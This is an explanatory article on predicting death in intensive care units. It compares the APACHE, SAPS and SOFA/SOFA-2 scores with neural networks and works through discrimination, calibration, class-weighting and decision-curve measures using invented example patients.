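# Interpretable deep learning for predicting death in intensive care, and how it compares with APACHE, SAPS and SOFA

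## Death in intensive care and the scores that predict it

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may fail, where staff and machines monitor them continuously. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, analyzed 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 ICUs in nine countries between 2014 and 2023, and 8.1% of the patients died in the unit. The share ranged from 4.0% in a Japanese registry to 20.5% in a French one. Other patients die later on an ordinary ward, so most models predict in-hospital mortality, meaning death in the ICU or later in the same hospital stay.

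Since the 1980s, doctors have estimated ICU patients' risk of death with severity scores, which are points systems that sum up how ill a patient is. The best-known families are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) and SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict death from the hour-by-hour record of a stay. A clinician can check a points total by hand, but not the output of a network, which may combine its inputs through many thousands of adjustable numbers. Many of the newer models therefore come with an explanation, such as a ranking of the measurements that raised a patient's predicted risk. How much these models add depends on what the ICU record contains and how the older scores already use it.

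### What an ICU records

Bedside monitors measure heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation continuously, and a nurse typically confirms one set of values in the electronic record about every hour. Laboratory values are recorded less often. A patient on a ventilator may have several blood gas tests a day, while kidney and liver function are often tested once a day or less. The record also includes treatments, such as drug doses and ventilator settings, and the times when staff changed them. Age, chronic illnesses, the reason for admission, and whether the patient came from an operating room are fixed for the whole stay.

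If these data are arranged in a grid, with a row for each hour and a column for each measurement, most of the cells are empty. Often nobody took the measurement because nobody expected it to be abnormal. Ranzani and colleagues calculated a total SOFA score for about 1.0 million patients, but only 116,481, roughly one in nine, had every measurement the score needs. In that fully measured group, 19.3% died in the ICU, compared with 9.5% of all the patients. Ranzani and colleagues think this is likely because staff collect more data on the sickest patients.

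A missing value therefore carries information. If there is no bilirubin value, the doctors were probably not worried about the liver. The scores crudely treat a missing value as normal. For SOFA-2, the 2025 version of SOFA, Ranzani and colleagues recommend giving 0 points for anything missing on the first day. After that, they recommend using the last known value, reasoning that staff who stop measuring something usually think it is stable. A neural network can use the pattern of testing itself as a predictor. This may improve predictions in the hospital that supplied the training data but make them misleading in a hospital with different testing habits.

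Gaps also come from the databases. Most models in this field rely on two public American ones. One of them, MIMIC (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), holds de-identified records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2022, according to *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, which used it to test the revised SOFA on patients who were not in the score's development data. Many older models use the previous version, MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012.

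The other database, eICU (the eICU Collaborative Research Database), covers many more hospitals than MIMIC. Ranzani and colleagues used data on 401,613 eICU patients from 339 hospitals, admitted in 2014–2015 and 2021–2022, of whom 7.0% died in the ICU. They could use only 289,000 of these patients for the total score, because some hospitals did not report the drugs used to maintain blood pressure.

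### APACHE and SAPS

The first APACHE score appeared in 1981. It used 34 variables and was based on 705 patients in two ICUs (Moreno 1997, *Performance of the ICU*). Its successor, APACHE II, is still widely used. In *APACHE II*, Knaus, Draper and colleagues (1985) cut the variables to 12 routine physiological measurements, plus age and previous health, and tested the score on 5,815 admissions to 13 hospitals. They intended it for sorting acutely ill patients by prognosis, helping researchers compare treatments, and comparing intensive care between hospitals or over time.

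To calculate APACHE II, clinicians take the most abnormal value of each measurement in the first 24 hours and score it from 0 to 4 by how far it is from normal. A panel of experts chose the measurements and their weights. The total can reach 71, with up to 60 points for physiology, 6 for age and 5 for severe chronic illness.

The developers of the later scores derived the weights from data using logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the inputs that best fits the observed deaths. SAPS II, from 1993, keeps the 24-hour window and uses 17 variables, including three serious underlying diseases: AIDS, metastatic cancer and blood cancer. The score converts directly into a risk of death without requiring a single diagnosis. This is a practical advantage because, as Moreno notes, choosing one admission diagnosis for an ICU patient is sometimes difficult or impossible.

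APACHE III, from 1991, used 78 diagnostic categories, with a separate equation for each. The equations were proprietary, which limited their use outside the United States. APACHE IV followed in 2006, adding more variables and using data from 2002 and 2003.

SAPS 3 uses only information from within an hour of ICU admission, whereas the other scores use the patient's worst values over 24 hours. With the longer window, if a unit gives poor care on the first day and lets a stable patient deteriorate, the predicted risk rises and a later death looks less surprising. A one-hour window largely avoids this problem, but probably makes the predictions slightly less accurate.

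In the SAPS 3 development study, half of the model's predictive power came from what doctors knew about the patient before ICU admission, such as age, chronic illness and time already spent in hospital. Another 22.5% came from the circumstances of the admission, and only 27.5% from measured physiology. A network given only vital signs would lack the first two kinds of information.

| Score | Year | Time window | Inputs | Points | Development data |
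|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE II | 1985 | Worst values, first 24 hours | 12 physiological measurements, age, chronic health | 0–71 | 5,815 admissions, 13 US hospitals |
| SAPS II | 1993 | Worst values, first 24 hours | 12 physiological measurements, age, type of admission, 3 diseases | 0–163 | 12,997 patients, 12 countries |
| SOFA | 1996 | Worst values of each day, repeated daily | 6 organ systems | 0–24 | Expert consensus, then small cohorts |
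| SAPS 3 | 2005 | Within 1 hour of ICU admission | 20 variables on history, admission and physiology | 0–217 | 16,784 patients, 303 ICUs |
| APACHE IV | 2006 | First ICU day | Similar to APACHE III, with additions | Equation gives the risk | 110,558 admissions, 45 US hospitals |
| SOFA-2 | 2025 | As SOFA | The same 6 systems, with current treatments | 0–24 | Expert consensus and 3.34 million admissions |

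### SOFA and its 2025 revision

*Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) states that the original SOFA score was meant to describe organ dysfunction and was never intended as a prognostic tool, although later studies found that it tracks mortality closely. A working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine drew up the score at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it two years later, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It grades six organ systems (brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting) from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades. It does not include age, diagnosis or medical history.

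A neural network that predicts death better than SOFA has outperformed a tool designed for another purpose. There is also no reason to expect SOFA's six equally weighted scales to give the best prediction of death possible from the same measurements, and some researchers have re-weighted them to predict death.

By 2025 SOFA had not been revised for almost 30 years, and intensive care had changed in that time. *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) describes how 60 experts reworked the definitions over several rounds of structured voting. Ranzani and colleagues then checked the proposals against patient data. They used four groups of patients (2.1 million people) to set the thresholds and six more (1.2 million), not used in development, for external validation.

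The six organ systems survived. The largest changes concern the lungs, circulation and kidneys:

- For the lungs, SOFA-2 counts high-flow oxygen and mask ventilation as support. It also covers machines that oxygenate the blood outside the body.
- For the circulation, it includes newer drugs and mechanical pumps, and it spreads patients more evenly over the scale. Under the old rules only 0.9% of patients scored exactly 2 points here; now 8.9% do.
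- For the kidneys, a patient on dialysis, or one who meets the criteria for it, scores 4.

Smaller changes affect the other systems. For example, a patient who needs drugs for delirium now scores at least 1 point for the brain. The experts also wanted to add the gut and the immune system, but the proposed gut score showed no association with death in the ICU, and the immune measures did not capture what the experts meant by immune dysfunction.

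SOFA-2 predicts death barely better than the original SOFA. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On first-day data, SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.81) and the original 0.77 (0.74 to 0.81). These figures come from the five groups of patients, about 1.0 million people, for whom a complete total score was available. They cover only deaths in the ICU because some registries did not record deaths on later wards. According to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, subsequent external validations found similar results.

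A small gain was to be expected, because Ranzani and colleagues write that they did not necessarily seek better prediction or aim to compete with APACHE, and in their rules they gave a clinically sensible description of organ failure priority over predictive accuracy. They also report an AUROC of 0.87 for the average SOFA-2 score over the ICU stay, but this is not comparable with the other figures because the average includes measurements from the patient's last days.

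### One patient, two scores

This example uses an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia who needs mask ventilation and a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. She has had no operation and has no severe chronic illness. The table shows her worst values in the first 24 hours, with APACHE II points from Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System* and SOFA-2 points from Ranzani and colleagues. A dash means the score does not use that item.

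| Item | Worst value | APACHE II | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.7 °C | 1 | – |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure 62 mm Hg; norepinephrine 0.1 µg/kg/min | 2 | 2 |
| Heart rate | 118 per minute | 2 | – |
| Breathing rate | 28 per minute | 1 | – |
| Oxygenation | Arterial oxygen 84 mm Hg on 60% oxygen; lung-to-blood gradient about 290 mm Hg | 2 | 3 |
| Arterial pH | 7.30 | 2 | – |
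| Sodium | 138 mmol/L | 0 | – |
| Potassium | 4.2 mmol/L | 0 | – |
| Creatinine (kidneys) | 1.7 mg/dL, no acute renal failure | 2 | 1 |
| Hematocrit | 34% | 0 | – |
| White blood cells | 17,000 per µL | 1 | – |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilirubin (liver) | 1.0 mg/dL | – | 0 |
| Platelets (clotting) | 130,000 per µL | – | 1 |
| Age | 68 | 5 | – |
| Chronic illness | None severe | 0 | – |
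| **Total** | | **19** | **8** |

Her SOFA-2 total is 8. It would have been 9 under the 1996 rules, which gave at least 3 points for any dose of norepinephrine. Neither total is a probability of death. In the analysis by Ranzani and colleagues, each extra SOFA-2 point multiplied the odds of dying in the ICU by about 1.38, but that is an average across their patients and is not part of the score.

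APACHE II does come with an equation for risk. It needs two further facts, whether the patient has just had emergency surgery and why she is in the ICU:

X = −3.517 + 0.146 × (APACHE II score) + 0.603 (only after emergency surgery) + diagnosis weight

Risk of death in hospital = 1 / (1 + e^(−X))

The second line converts any value of X to a probability between 0 and 1. Medical Algorithms' *Computing the Predicted Death Rate for Acutely Ill Patients with APACHE II* gives respiratory failure from infection a weight of 0. So X = −3.517 + 0.146 × 19 = −0.743, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.743), or 32.2%. MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System by Diagnosis* and ClinCalc's *APACHE II Calculator*, which both cite the 1985 paper, give the same equation.

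The diagnosis weight can matter more than the points. With the same 19 points, a patient with respiratory failure from a tumor (weight 0.891) would have a predicted risk of death of 54%, and one with a drug overdose (weight −3.353) a risk of under 2%. An APACHE II score therefore cannot give a patient's risk on its own, and a study that uses only the score as its benchmark leaves out part of the model.

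### What hospitals use the scores for

The most established use of these scores is comparing ICUs. An auditor adds up the predicted risks of all the patients in a unit to get the expected number of deaths, then divides the actual number by it. The result is the standardized mortality ratio, and a value above 1 means more deaths than predicted. *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)* describes how Scotland's national audit used APACHE II this way.

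The ratio of observed to predicted deaths is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. *Comparison of outcome from intensive care admission after adjustment for case mix* applied APACHE III to 17 British units and found 23% more deaths than predicted, with a ratio significantly above 1 in 11 units. British intensive care may have been worse than American, or the American equation may not have fitted British patients. The data could not distinguish between these explanations, even though the model ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.89.

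People can also game the comparison. Moreno cites New York State, where the reported rate of congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% of patients in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991, after the state began publishing risk-adjusted results for heart surgeons. Heart failure is a risk factor, so recording it makes a patient's death count less against the surgeon. A hospital can also improve its figures by discharging dying patients so that they die elsewhere. The models do not cover everyone, either. In one European study, 23.1% of patients overall, and as many as 62.2% in a single unit, had diagnoses that SAPS II excludes, such as burns and acute coronary disease.

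Researchers running clinical trials use the scores mainly to describe their patients. If two treatment groups have similar average APACHE II scores, they probably started out about equally ill. Readers can also use the scores to judge whether the patients resemble their own. SOFA has a further role in trials because doctors define sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection, and they use SOFA to measure that dysfunction.

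Most of these scores are poorly suited to triage, the decision about who gets an ICU bed. APACHE II and SAPS II need up to 24 hours of data from inside the ICU, so they are available only after that decision. SAPS 3 is ready within the hour, but it was developed from patients whom doctors had already chosen to admit, so it cannot show what would have happened to them on an ordinary ward.

Patients' families might care most about using the scores to predict whether one person will survive. Merck's reference text for clinicians rates the scores as moderately accurate for this and more valuable for monitoring quality and for research. The invented patient shows why. Her 32.2% means that about 32 in 100 patients with her score and diagnosis would die if they received the care of the American ICUs that supplied the data between 1979 and 1982. Care has changed since then, and the predictions of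 old scores drift away from actual death rates.

Scores can also give widely different risks for the same patient. ClinCalc's *Combination ICU Mortality Calculator* shows a demonstration patient who also has 19 APACHE II points and a 32.2% risk of death. SAPS II puts the same patient's risk at 53%, and SOFA puts it at 15 to 20%. A doctor who saw only one of these estimates would have a quite different conversation with the family depending on which it was.

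### Why clinicians ask for reasons

A doctor who doubts a points score can trace where it came from. Five of the invented patient's 19 points are for her age. If the pH of 7.30 came from a mislabeled sample, the doctor can subtract 2 points and recalculate. The doctor can't check a network's output of "32%" this way unless somebody adds a way to do so.

The best-known argument for using an interpretable model comes from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to the ICU,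 and the intensive treatment lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that produced the low death rate.

In the original account, the researchers found the problem through a rule learner, a program that produces readable if-then statements. One of its rules was that asthma lowers risk. Later papers often describe the model as a neural network. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues assume that the networks had picked up the same asthma pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting them. The researchers judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have corrected for the asthma pattern because they knew about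 it, but they worried about similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

The severity scores can mislead in the same way. APACHE II gives drug overdose a weight of −3.353, which lowers the predicted risk of death. Most of these patients survive, in part because an ICU keeps them breathing until the drug wears off. Every model that predicts death in intensive care learns from patients whom doctors were treating, so a low predicted risk means a low risk with the usual treatment, not that the condition is harmless. APACHE II's weight is at least printed in a table, where any doctor can see it and object to it.

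## How discrimination and calibration are measured

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk, giving those who die a higher predicted risk than those who survive. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who die. A model that predicts that 10% of a group will die when 20% do is poorly calibrated. A model can have one without the other, as APACHE III did in the British units, where it ranked patients well but predicted too few deaths.

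### Ranking ten patients

The ten patients in this table are invented. The third column shows the same predictions cut in half.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Halved risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | Died |
| B | 60% | 30% | Survived |
| C | 50% | 25% | Died |
| D | 40% | 20% | Survived |
| E | 25% | 12.5% | Died |
| F | 15% | 7.5% | Survived |
| G | 12% | 6% | Survived |
| H | 8% | 4% | Survived |
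| I | 6% | 3% | Survived |
| J | 4% | 2% | Survived |

The AUROC is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one survivor, in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, with ties counted as half. Three deaths and seven survivors make 21 pairs. Among the patients who died, A ranks above all seven survivors, C above six (all but B), and E above five (all but B and D). That is 18 correct pairs out of 21, so the AUROC is 0.86.

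Halving every risk doesn't change the order, so the count is still 18 out of 21. But the original risks add up to 3 expected deaths, which is how many patients died, and the halved risks add up to only 1.5. A hospital that relied on the halved model would expect half as many deaths as actually occur, and it couldn't detect this from the AUROC.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of deaths a model correctly predicts against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, at every cut-off. If each patient who died is paired with each who survived, the area under the curve equals the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. Some researchers grade AUROC values. For example, Falcão, Barros and colleagues (2019), in *The prognostic accuracy evaluation of SAPS 3, SOFA and APACHE II scores*, rate 0.80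 to 0.90 as good and 0.70 to 0.80 as fair. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that no AUROC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful, because the measure ignores the consequences of its errors.

### Cut-offs and the death rate

Doctors often need a yes or no, such as whether to call a senior colleague. A cut-off turns risks into two groups. With a cut-off of 30%, the model flags patients A, B, C and D as high risk. Two of them died (true positives) and two survived (false positives). Among the six patients below the cut-off, E died (a false negative) and five survived (true negatives). The usual measures follow from these four counts:

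- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of deaths that the model flags: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- Specificity is the share of survivors that it leaves unflagged: 5 of 7, or 71%.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who die: 2 of 4, or 50%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who survive: 5 of 6, or 83%.

Sensitivity looks only at patients who died and specificity only at survivors, so neither changes just because deaths become rarer. They can still differ between hospitals if the patients are ill in different ways. Positive predictive value mixes the two groups and depends directly on the death rate:

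Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × death rate) / [sensitivity × death rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − death rate)]

If a model had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 51% of the patients it flagged would die in the French registry mentioned earlier, where ICU mortality was 20.5%. In the Japanese registry, where mortality was 4.0%, only 14% would die, so six of every seven alarms would be false. The model would be equally good at separating patients who die from those who survive in both registries.

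Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is misleading when deaths are rare. If 8% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 92% accurate. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, avoids this problem but leaves out true negatives.

Many papers on neural networks also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots precision against recall for every cut-off. A common way to approximate the area is to go down the ranked list, note the precision at each death, and take the average. For the ten patients, the precision is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/5 at E, so the average is 0.76.

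Now suppose that each survivor in the table stands for ten identical ones, so that the death rate falls from 30% to about 4%. The AUROC stays at 0.86, because 180 of 210 pairs are in the right order. The precision drops to 2/12 at C and 3/23 at E, and the average falls to 0.43, even though the model gives each patient the same risk as before. AUPRCs from different databases therefore can't be compared unless the death rates are similar.

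Some researchers recommend the AUPRC for rare outcomes because they think the AUROC makes models look too good. Van Calster and colleagues reject this argument. They say the AUPRC is lower than the AUROC because it measures something else, and that it has no clear interpretation. The AUPRC does show how quickly false alarms increase when few patients die, but a hospital can learn that more directly from the positive predictive value at the cut-off it plans to use.

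### Calibration

The simplest check on calibration is the observed-to-expected ratio, which auditors call the standardized mortality ratio. For the ten patients it is 3/3 = 1, and with their predicted risks halved it is 3/1.5 = 2.

Two further measures use odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Statisticians take the logarithm of the odds and fit two small regressions to the test data:

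Log-odds of death = a + predicted log-odds

Log-odds of death = a′ + b × predicted log-odds

The calibration intercept, a, is ideally 0. A positive intercept means the predictions are too low on average, and a negative intercept means they are too high. For the ten patients, the intercept is 0 with the original risks and 1.06 with the halved risks.

The number b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a′ of 0, for example, 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% would die, as would 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. When researchers test a model on patients like those it was trained on, a slope below 1 is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned chance patterns in its training data.

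Van Calster and colleagues give a real example from gynecology. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Its calibration slope was 0.93, close to ideal, which means the spread of its predicted risks was about right. But nearly all the predicted risks were too low, with 23% more malignant tumors than predicted and a calibration intercept of 0.81.

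A calibration plot can reveal errors that cancel out in these averages, such as when a model overstates low risks and understates high ones. It plots the observed death rate against the predicted risk, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Researchers either group patients by predicted risk, often into ten groups of equal size, or draw a smoothed curve through the individual predictions. The expected calibration error, common in machine-learning papers, is the average size of the gap between predicted and observed rates across the groups. It doesn't show the direction of the errors, and it depends on how the patients were grouped.

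A calibration plot can look perfect even when the predictions are wrong for some subgroups, because it groups patients by predicted risk and averages their outcomes. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the true risk might be 30% for those with cancer and 15% for the rest. Separate plots for important subgroups can detect this, but no test can check every combination of characteristics.

The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Patient A contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and patient B contributes (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. The average over all ten patients is 0.142, and halving the predicted risks worsens it to 0.183.

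A Brier score is hard to interpret without the death rate. A model that gives every patient the average risk p scores p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the patients die and 0.09 when a tenth do. Schoe, Bakhshi-Raiez and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality prediction by SOFA score in ICU-patients after cardiac surgery*, tested five models on 36,632 Dutch patients, of whom 2.2% died in hospital. They describe the models' Brier scores of 0.019 to 0.020 as good accuracy, but giving every patient a risk of 2.2% would have scored about 0.0215, so the models' scores were only around a tenth lower. The scaled Brier score measures this improvement. It is 1 minus the model's score divided by the score of the average-risk model, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. For the ten patients it is 1 − 0.142/0.21 = 0.32.

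### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

For decades, most ICU studies judged calibration with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries*, a systematic review, found 82 evaluations that reported calibration, and all of them used it. The test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and compares observed with expected deaths. Stat-Ease's *Hosmer-Lemeshow Chi-Squared Test*, part of a software manual, gives this formula:

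HL = sum over the groups of (observed deaths − expected deaths)² / [n × r × (1 − r)]

Here n is the number of patients in a group and r is their average predicted risk. A large total is unlikely if the model is perfectly calibrated. With ten groups, researchers usually reject the model when the total exceeds about 15.5 (p < 0.05).

No model is perfectly calibrated, and the total grows with the number of patients even when the error in predicted risk stays the same. Suppose a group has a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 11%. If the group has 500 patients, 50 deaths are predicted and about 55 occur, which adds 5²/45 = 0.6 to the total. If it has 5,000 patients, 500 deaths are predicted and about 550 occur, which adds 50²/450 = 5.6. If all ten groups were off to the same extent, the model would probably pass the test in the small study, with a total of around 6 plus some chance variation,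 but fail it in the large study, with a total above 50.

*Assessing the calibration of mortality benchmarks in critical care* (2007) measured how sample size affects the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, using 1,000 simulated ICU datasets of each size. When observed mortality differed from predicted mortality by 0.4%, the test rejected the model in 10% of datasets with 5,000 patients, 34% with 10,000, and 100% with 50,000. When the fit was perfect, the number of patients made no difference.

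In a small study, a model can pass the test even when its calibration is poor. APACHE II and SAPS 3 passed in Falcão and colleagues' study of 3,008 Brazilian surgical patients, although the calibration plots showed poor agreement at the extremes of risk. Schoe and colleagues tested five models in more than 36,000 patients, and all five failed for hospital death, even though the researchers had first adjusted the older scores' predicted risks to the same patients. They attribute the failure to poor predictions for high-risk patients, which their plots show. With so many patients, the test result alone could not have shown whether the error was serious or trivial.

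*External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)* added the calibration regression because the Hosmer-Lemeshow test does not measure how large an error is. *External validation of prognostic models for critically ill patients* (2007), which drew samples of different sizes from 41,239 Dutch admissions, advises against using calibration tests in external validation at all. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) tries to fix the test by using resampling to estimate how often it would reject the model in a sample of a standard size, such as 500 or 1,000 patients. The result then depends on the size chosen, and with 5,000 patients the test becomes very strict again. A calibration plot with confidence intervals avoids the problem because readers can see how large the errors are and decide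 whether they matter.

### When deaths count extra in training

Only a small minority of ICU stays end in death, which machine-learning researchers call class imbalance. Some developers of ICU networks respond by counting each death several times in training. This changes what the predicted risks mean, and the size of the change can be found with a short calculation.

Training adjusts a network to make a total penalty, the loss, as small as possible. If the network predicts a risk q, the standard penalty is −log(q) for a patient who dies and −log(1 − q) for one who survives. A weighted loss multiplies the penalty for deaths by a number w. Now take a large group of similar patients whose true risk is p. Their average penalty is:

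Loss = −w × p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest where its slope with respect to q is zero:

−w × p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0

Rearranging gives:

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

The left side is the predicted odds and p/(1 − p) is the true odds. The network does best by reporting the true odds multiplied by w. A patient with a true risk of 10% has true odds of 1/9. With w = 10, the network reports odds of 10/9, which is a risk of 10/19, or about 53%. A cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to reported odds of 1, so the true odds are 1/10 and the true risk is 1/11, or about 9%. Doctors therefore can't take a prediction above 0.5 to mean that the patient is more likely to die than to survive.

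The order of the patients does not change, so the weighting does not affect the AUROC in this calculation. To recover the true risk, divide the odds by w again:

p = q / [q + w × (1 − q)]

For q = 10/19 and w = 10, the correction gives back 10%. On the log-odds scale, it subtracts the natural logarithm of w, which is 2.30 when w is 10.

In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) derived an equivalent formula and tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with equal weights and with weights equivalent to w = 9 and w = 99. Before correction, only the equally weighted network was calibrated. The others overstated the risk by about as much as the formula predicted, and the correction moved their calibration curves onto the diagonal.

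The formula is exact only if training finds the minimum, and a network that overfits or stops early may be miscalibrated in other ways. It is safer to recalibrate the model on patients from the unweighted data. A developer fits the intercept, or the intercept and slope, from the calibration regressions above and uses the result to adjust every prediction, which can't improve how the model ranks patients.

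Developers can also balance the data before training, with much the same effect, by discarding survivors, duplicating deaths or creating artificial deaths with values between those of real ones. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tried all three in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, a fifth of them malignant. The training data had 4.2 benign tumors for each malignant one, so the calculation above predicts an intercept of about −log(4.2) = −1.44. The actual intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, compared with about 0.05 without balancing. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing.

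Balancing raised sensitivity at the 0.5 cut-off from about 30% to around 70%. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues got a similar result from the unbalanced model by lowering the cut-off to 0.19, the share of malignant tumors in the training data. Better sensitivity at a fixed cut-off is therefore not evidence of a better model. Their study used logistic regression, so it does not rule out that weighting helps some networks to train.

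### Decision curves

None of these measures shows whether using a model leads to better decisions. Decision-curve analysis tries to, by putting a price on false alarms. Suppose an ICU wants a senior doctor to review every patient whose risk of death is at least 20%. Choosing 20% implies a view about costs. The unit accepts up to four reviews of patients who would survive for each review of a patient who would die, so one unnecessary review costs a quarter of what a useful one is worth. In general, for a threshold t:

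Net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

In the table of ten patients, the original model flags A to E. Three of them died and two survived, so the net benefit is 3/10 − 2/10 × 1/4 = 0.25. This is equivalent to finding 25 deaths per 100 patients with no false alarms. Reviewing all ten patients gives 3/10 − 7/10 × 1/4 = 0.125, and reviewing nobody gives 0. The model is worth using at this threshold because its net benefit is higher than both.

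The next table compares the original model with the halved version and with a version whose odds are multiplied by 10, as would happen with a weighted loss.

| Predictions | AUROC | Observed/expected | Intercept | Brier score | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.25 |
| Halved risks | 0.86 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Odds × 10 | 0.86 | 0.44 | −2.30 | 0.289 | 0.125 |

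The halved model misses patient E. The model with inflated odds gives even patient J a risk of 29%, so it flags everyone and is no better than having no model. The unit could restore the net benefit to 0.25 by raising the cut-off to 71%, which corresponds to a true risk of 20%, but only if staff knew about the weighting.

A decision curve repeats the calculation for a range of thresholds. Falcão and colleagues drew curves for APACHE II, SAPS 3 and SOFA and found that all three were useful for thresholds between 10% and 40%. Outside that range, they did no better than treating everybody or nobody. The three curves were similar, even though the AUROC for in-hospital mortality ranged from 0.74 for SOFA to 0.79 for SAPS 3. The curves may overstate how useful the scores are, because the researchers converted the scores to risks with a regression that they seem to have fitted to the same patients.

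The threshold should depend on the decision being made. A review takes an hour of a doctor's time, so a low threshold makes sense. Using a predicted risk to limit treatment would require a far higher threshold, if it were acceptable at all. It could also distort the evidence, because if doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, those patients die and the model looks accurate. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after hospitals start using it and still harm patients through such self-fulfilling predictions.

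### What guidelines ask authors to report

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reporting checklist for prediction models, and its 27 items apply equally to regression and machine learning. Under it, authors should name and justify every performance measure and plot they used, and give results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They should also say how they chose any cut-off and, if they used a method to address class imbalance, why and how they did so and whether they recalibrated the model afterward. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a poor model. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a tool for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist.

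*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging the quality of a study, 16 about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was tested. One is whether developers who corrected for class imbalance then recalibrated the model or its predictions. Another is whether they tested the model on data without the correction, since inflated risks would look right in a test set with artificially many deaths. A third is whether the evaluation was appropriate, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit given as examples.

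*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific advice on measures. It examines 32 measures and calls four items essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. It describes the Hosmer-Lemeshow test as outdated and warns against accuracy, F1 and the AUPRC.

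One of its criteria is that a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Accuracy and F1 fail this criterion at most clinically sensible cut-offs. When the researchers recalibrated ADNEX, its risks became more realistic and its Brier score improved, but its accuracy and F1 score at the 10% cut-off got worse. Choosing between the two versions by accuracy would therefore have favoured the one with less realistic risks.

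These three documents agree closely, but Collins, Moons and Van Calster co-wrote all of them, so they are not three independent opinions. Other researchers still recommend the AUPRC and F1 for rare outcomes.

Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration matters less when researchers test a model on the population that supplied its training data, because the average risk should be about right anyway. It is a more serious test in a different hospital. Van Calster and colleagues also cite an early rule of thumb that such a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome, or about 1,250 to 2,500 admissions in an ICU population with 8% mortality.

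## Retrospective studies of networks with attention

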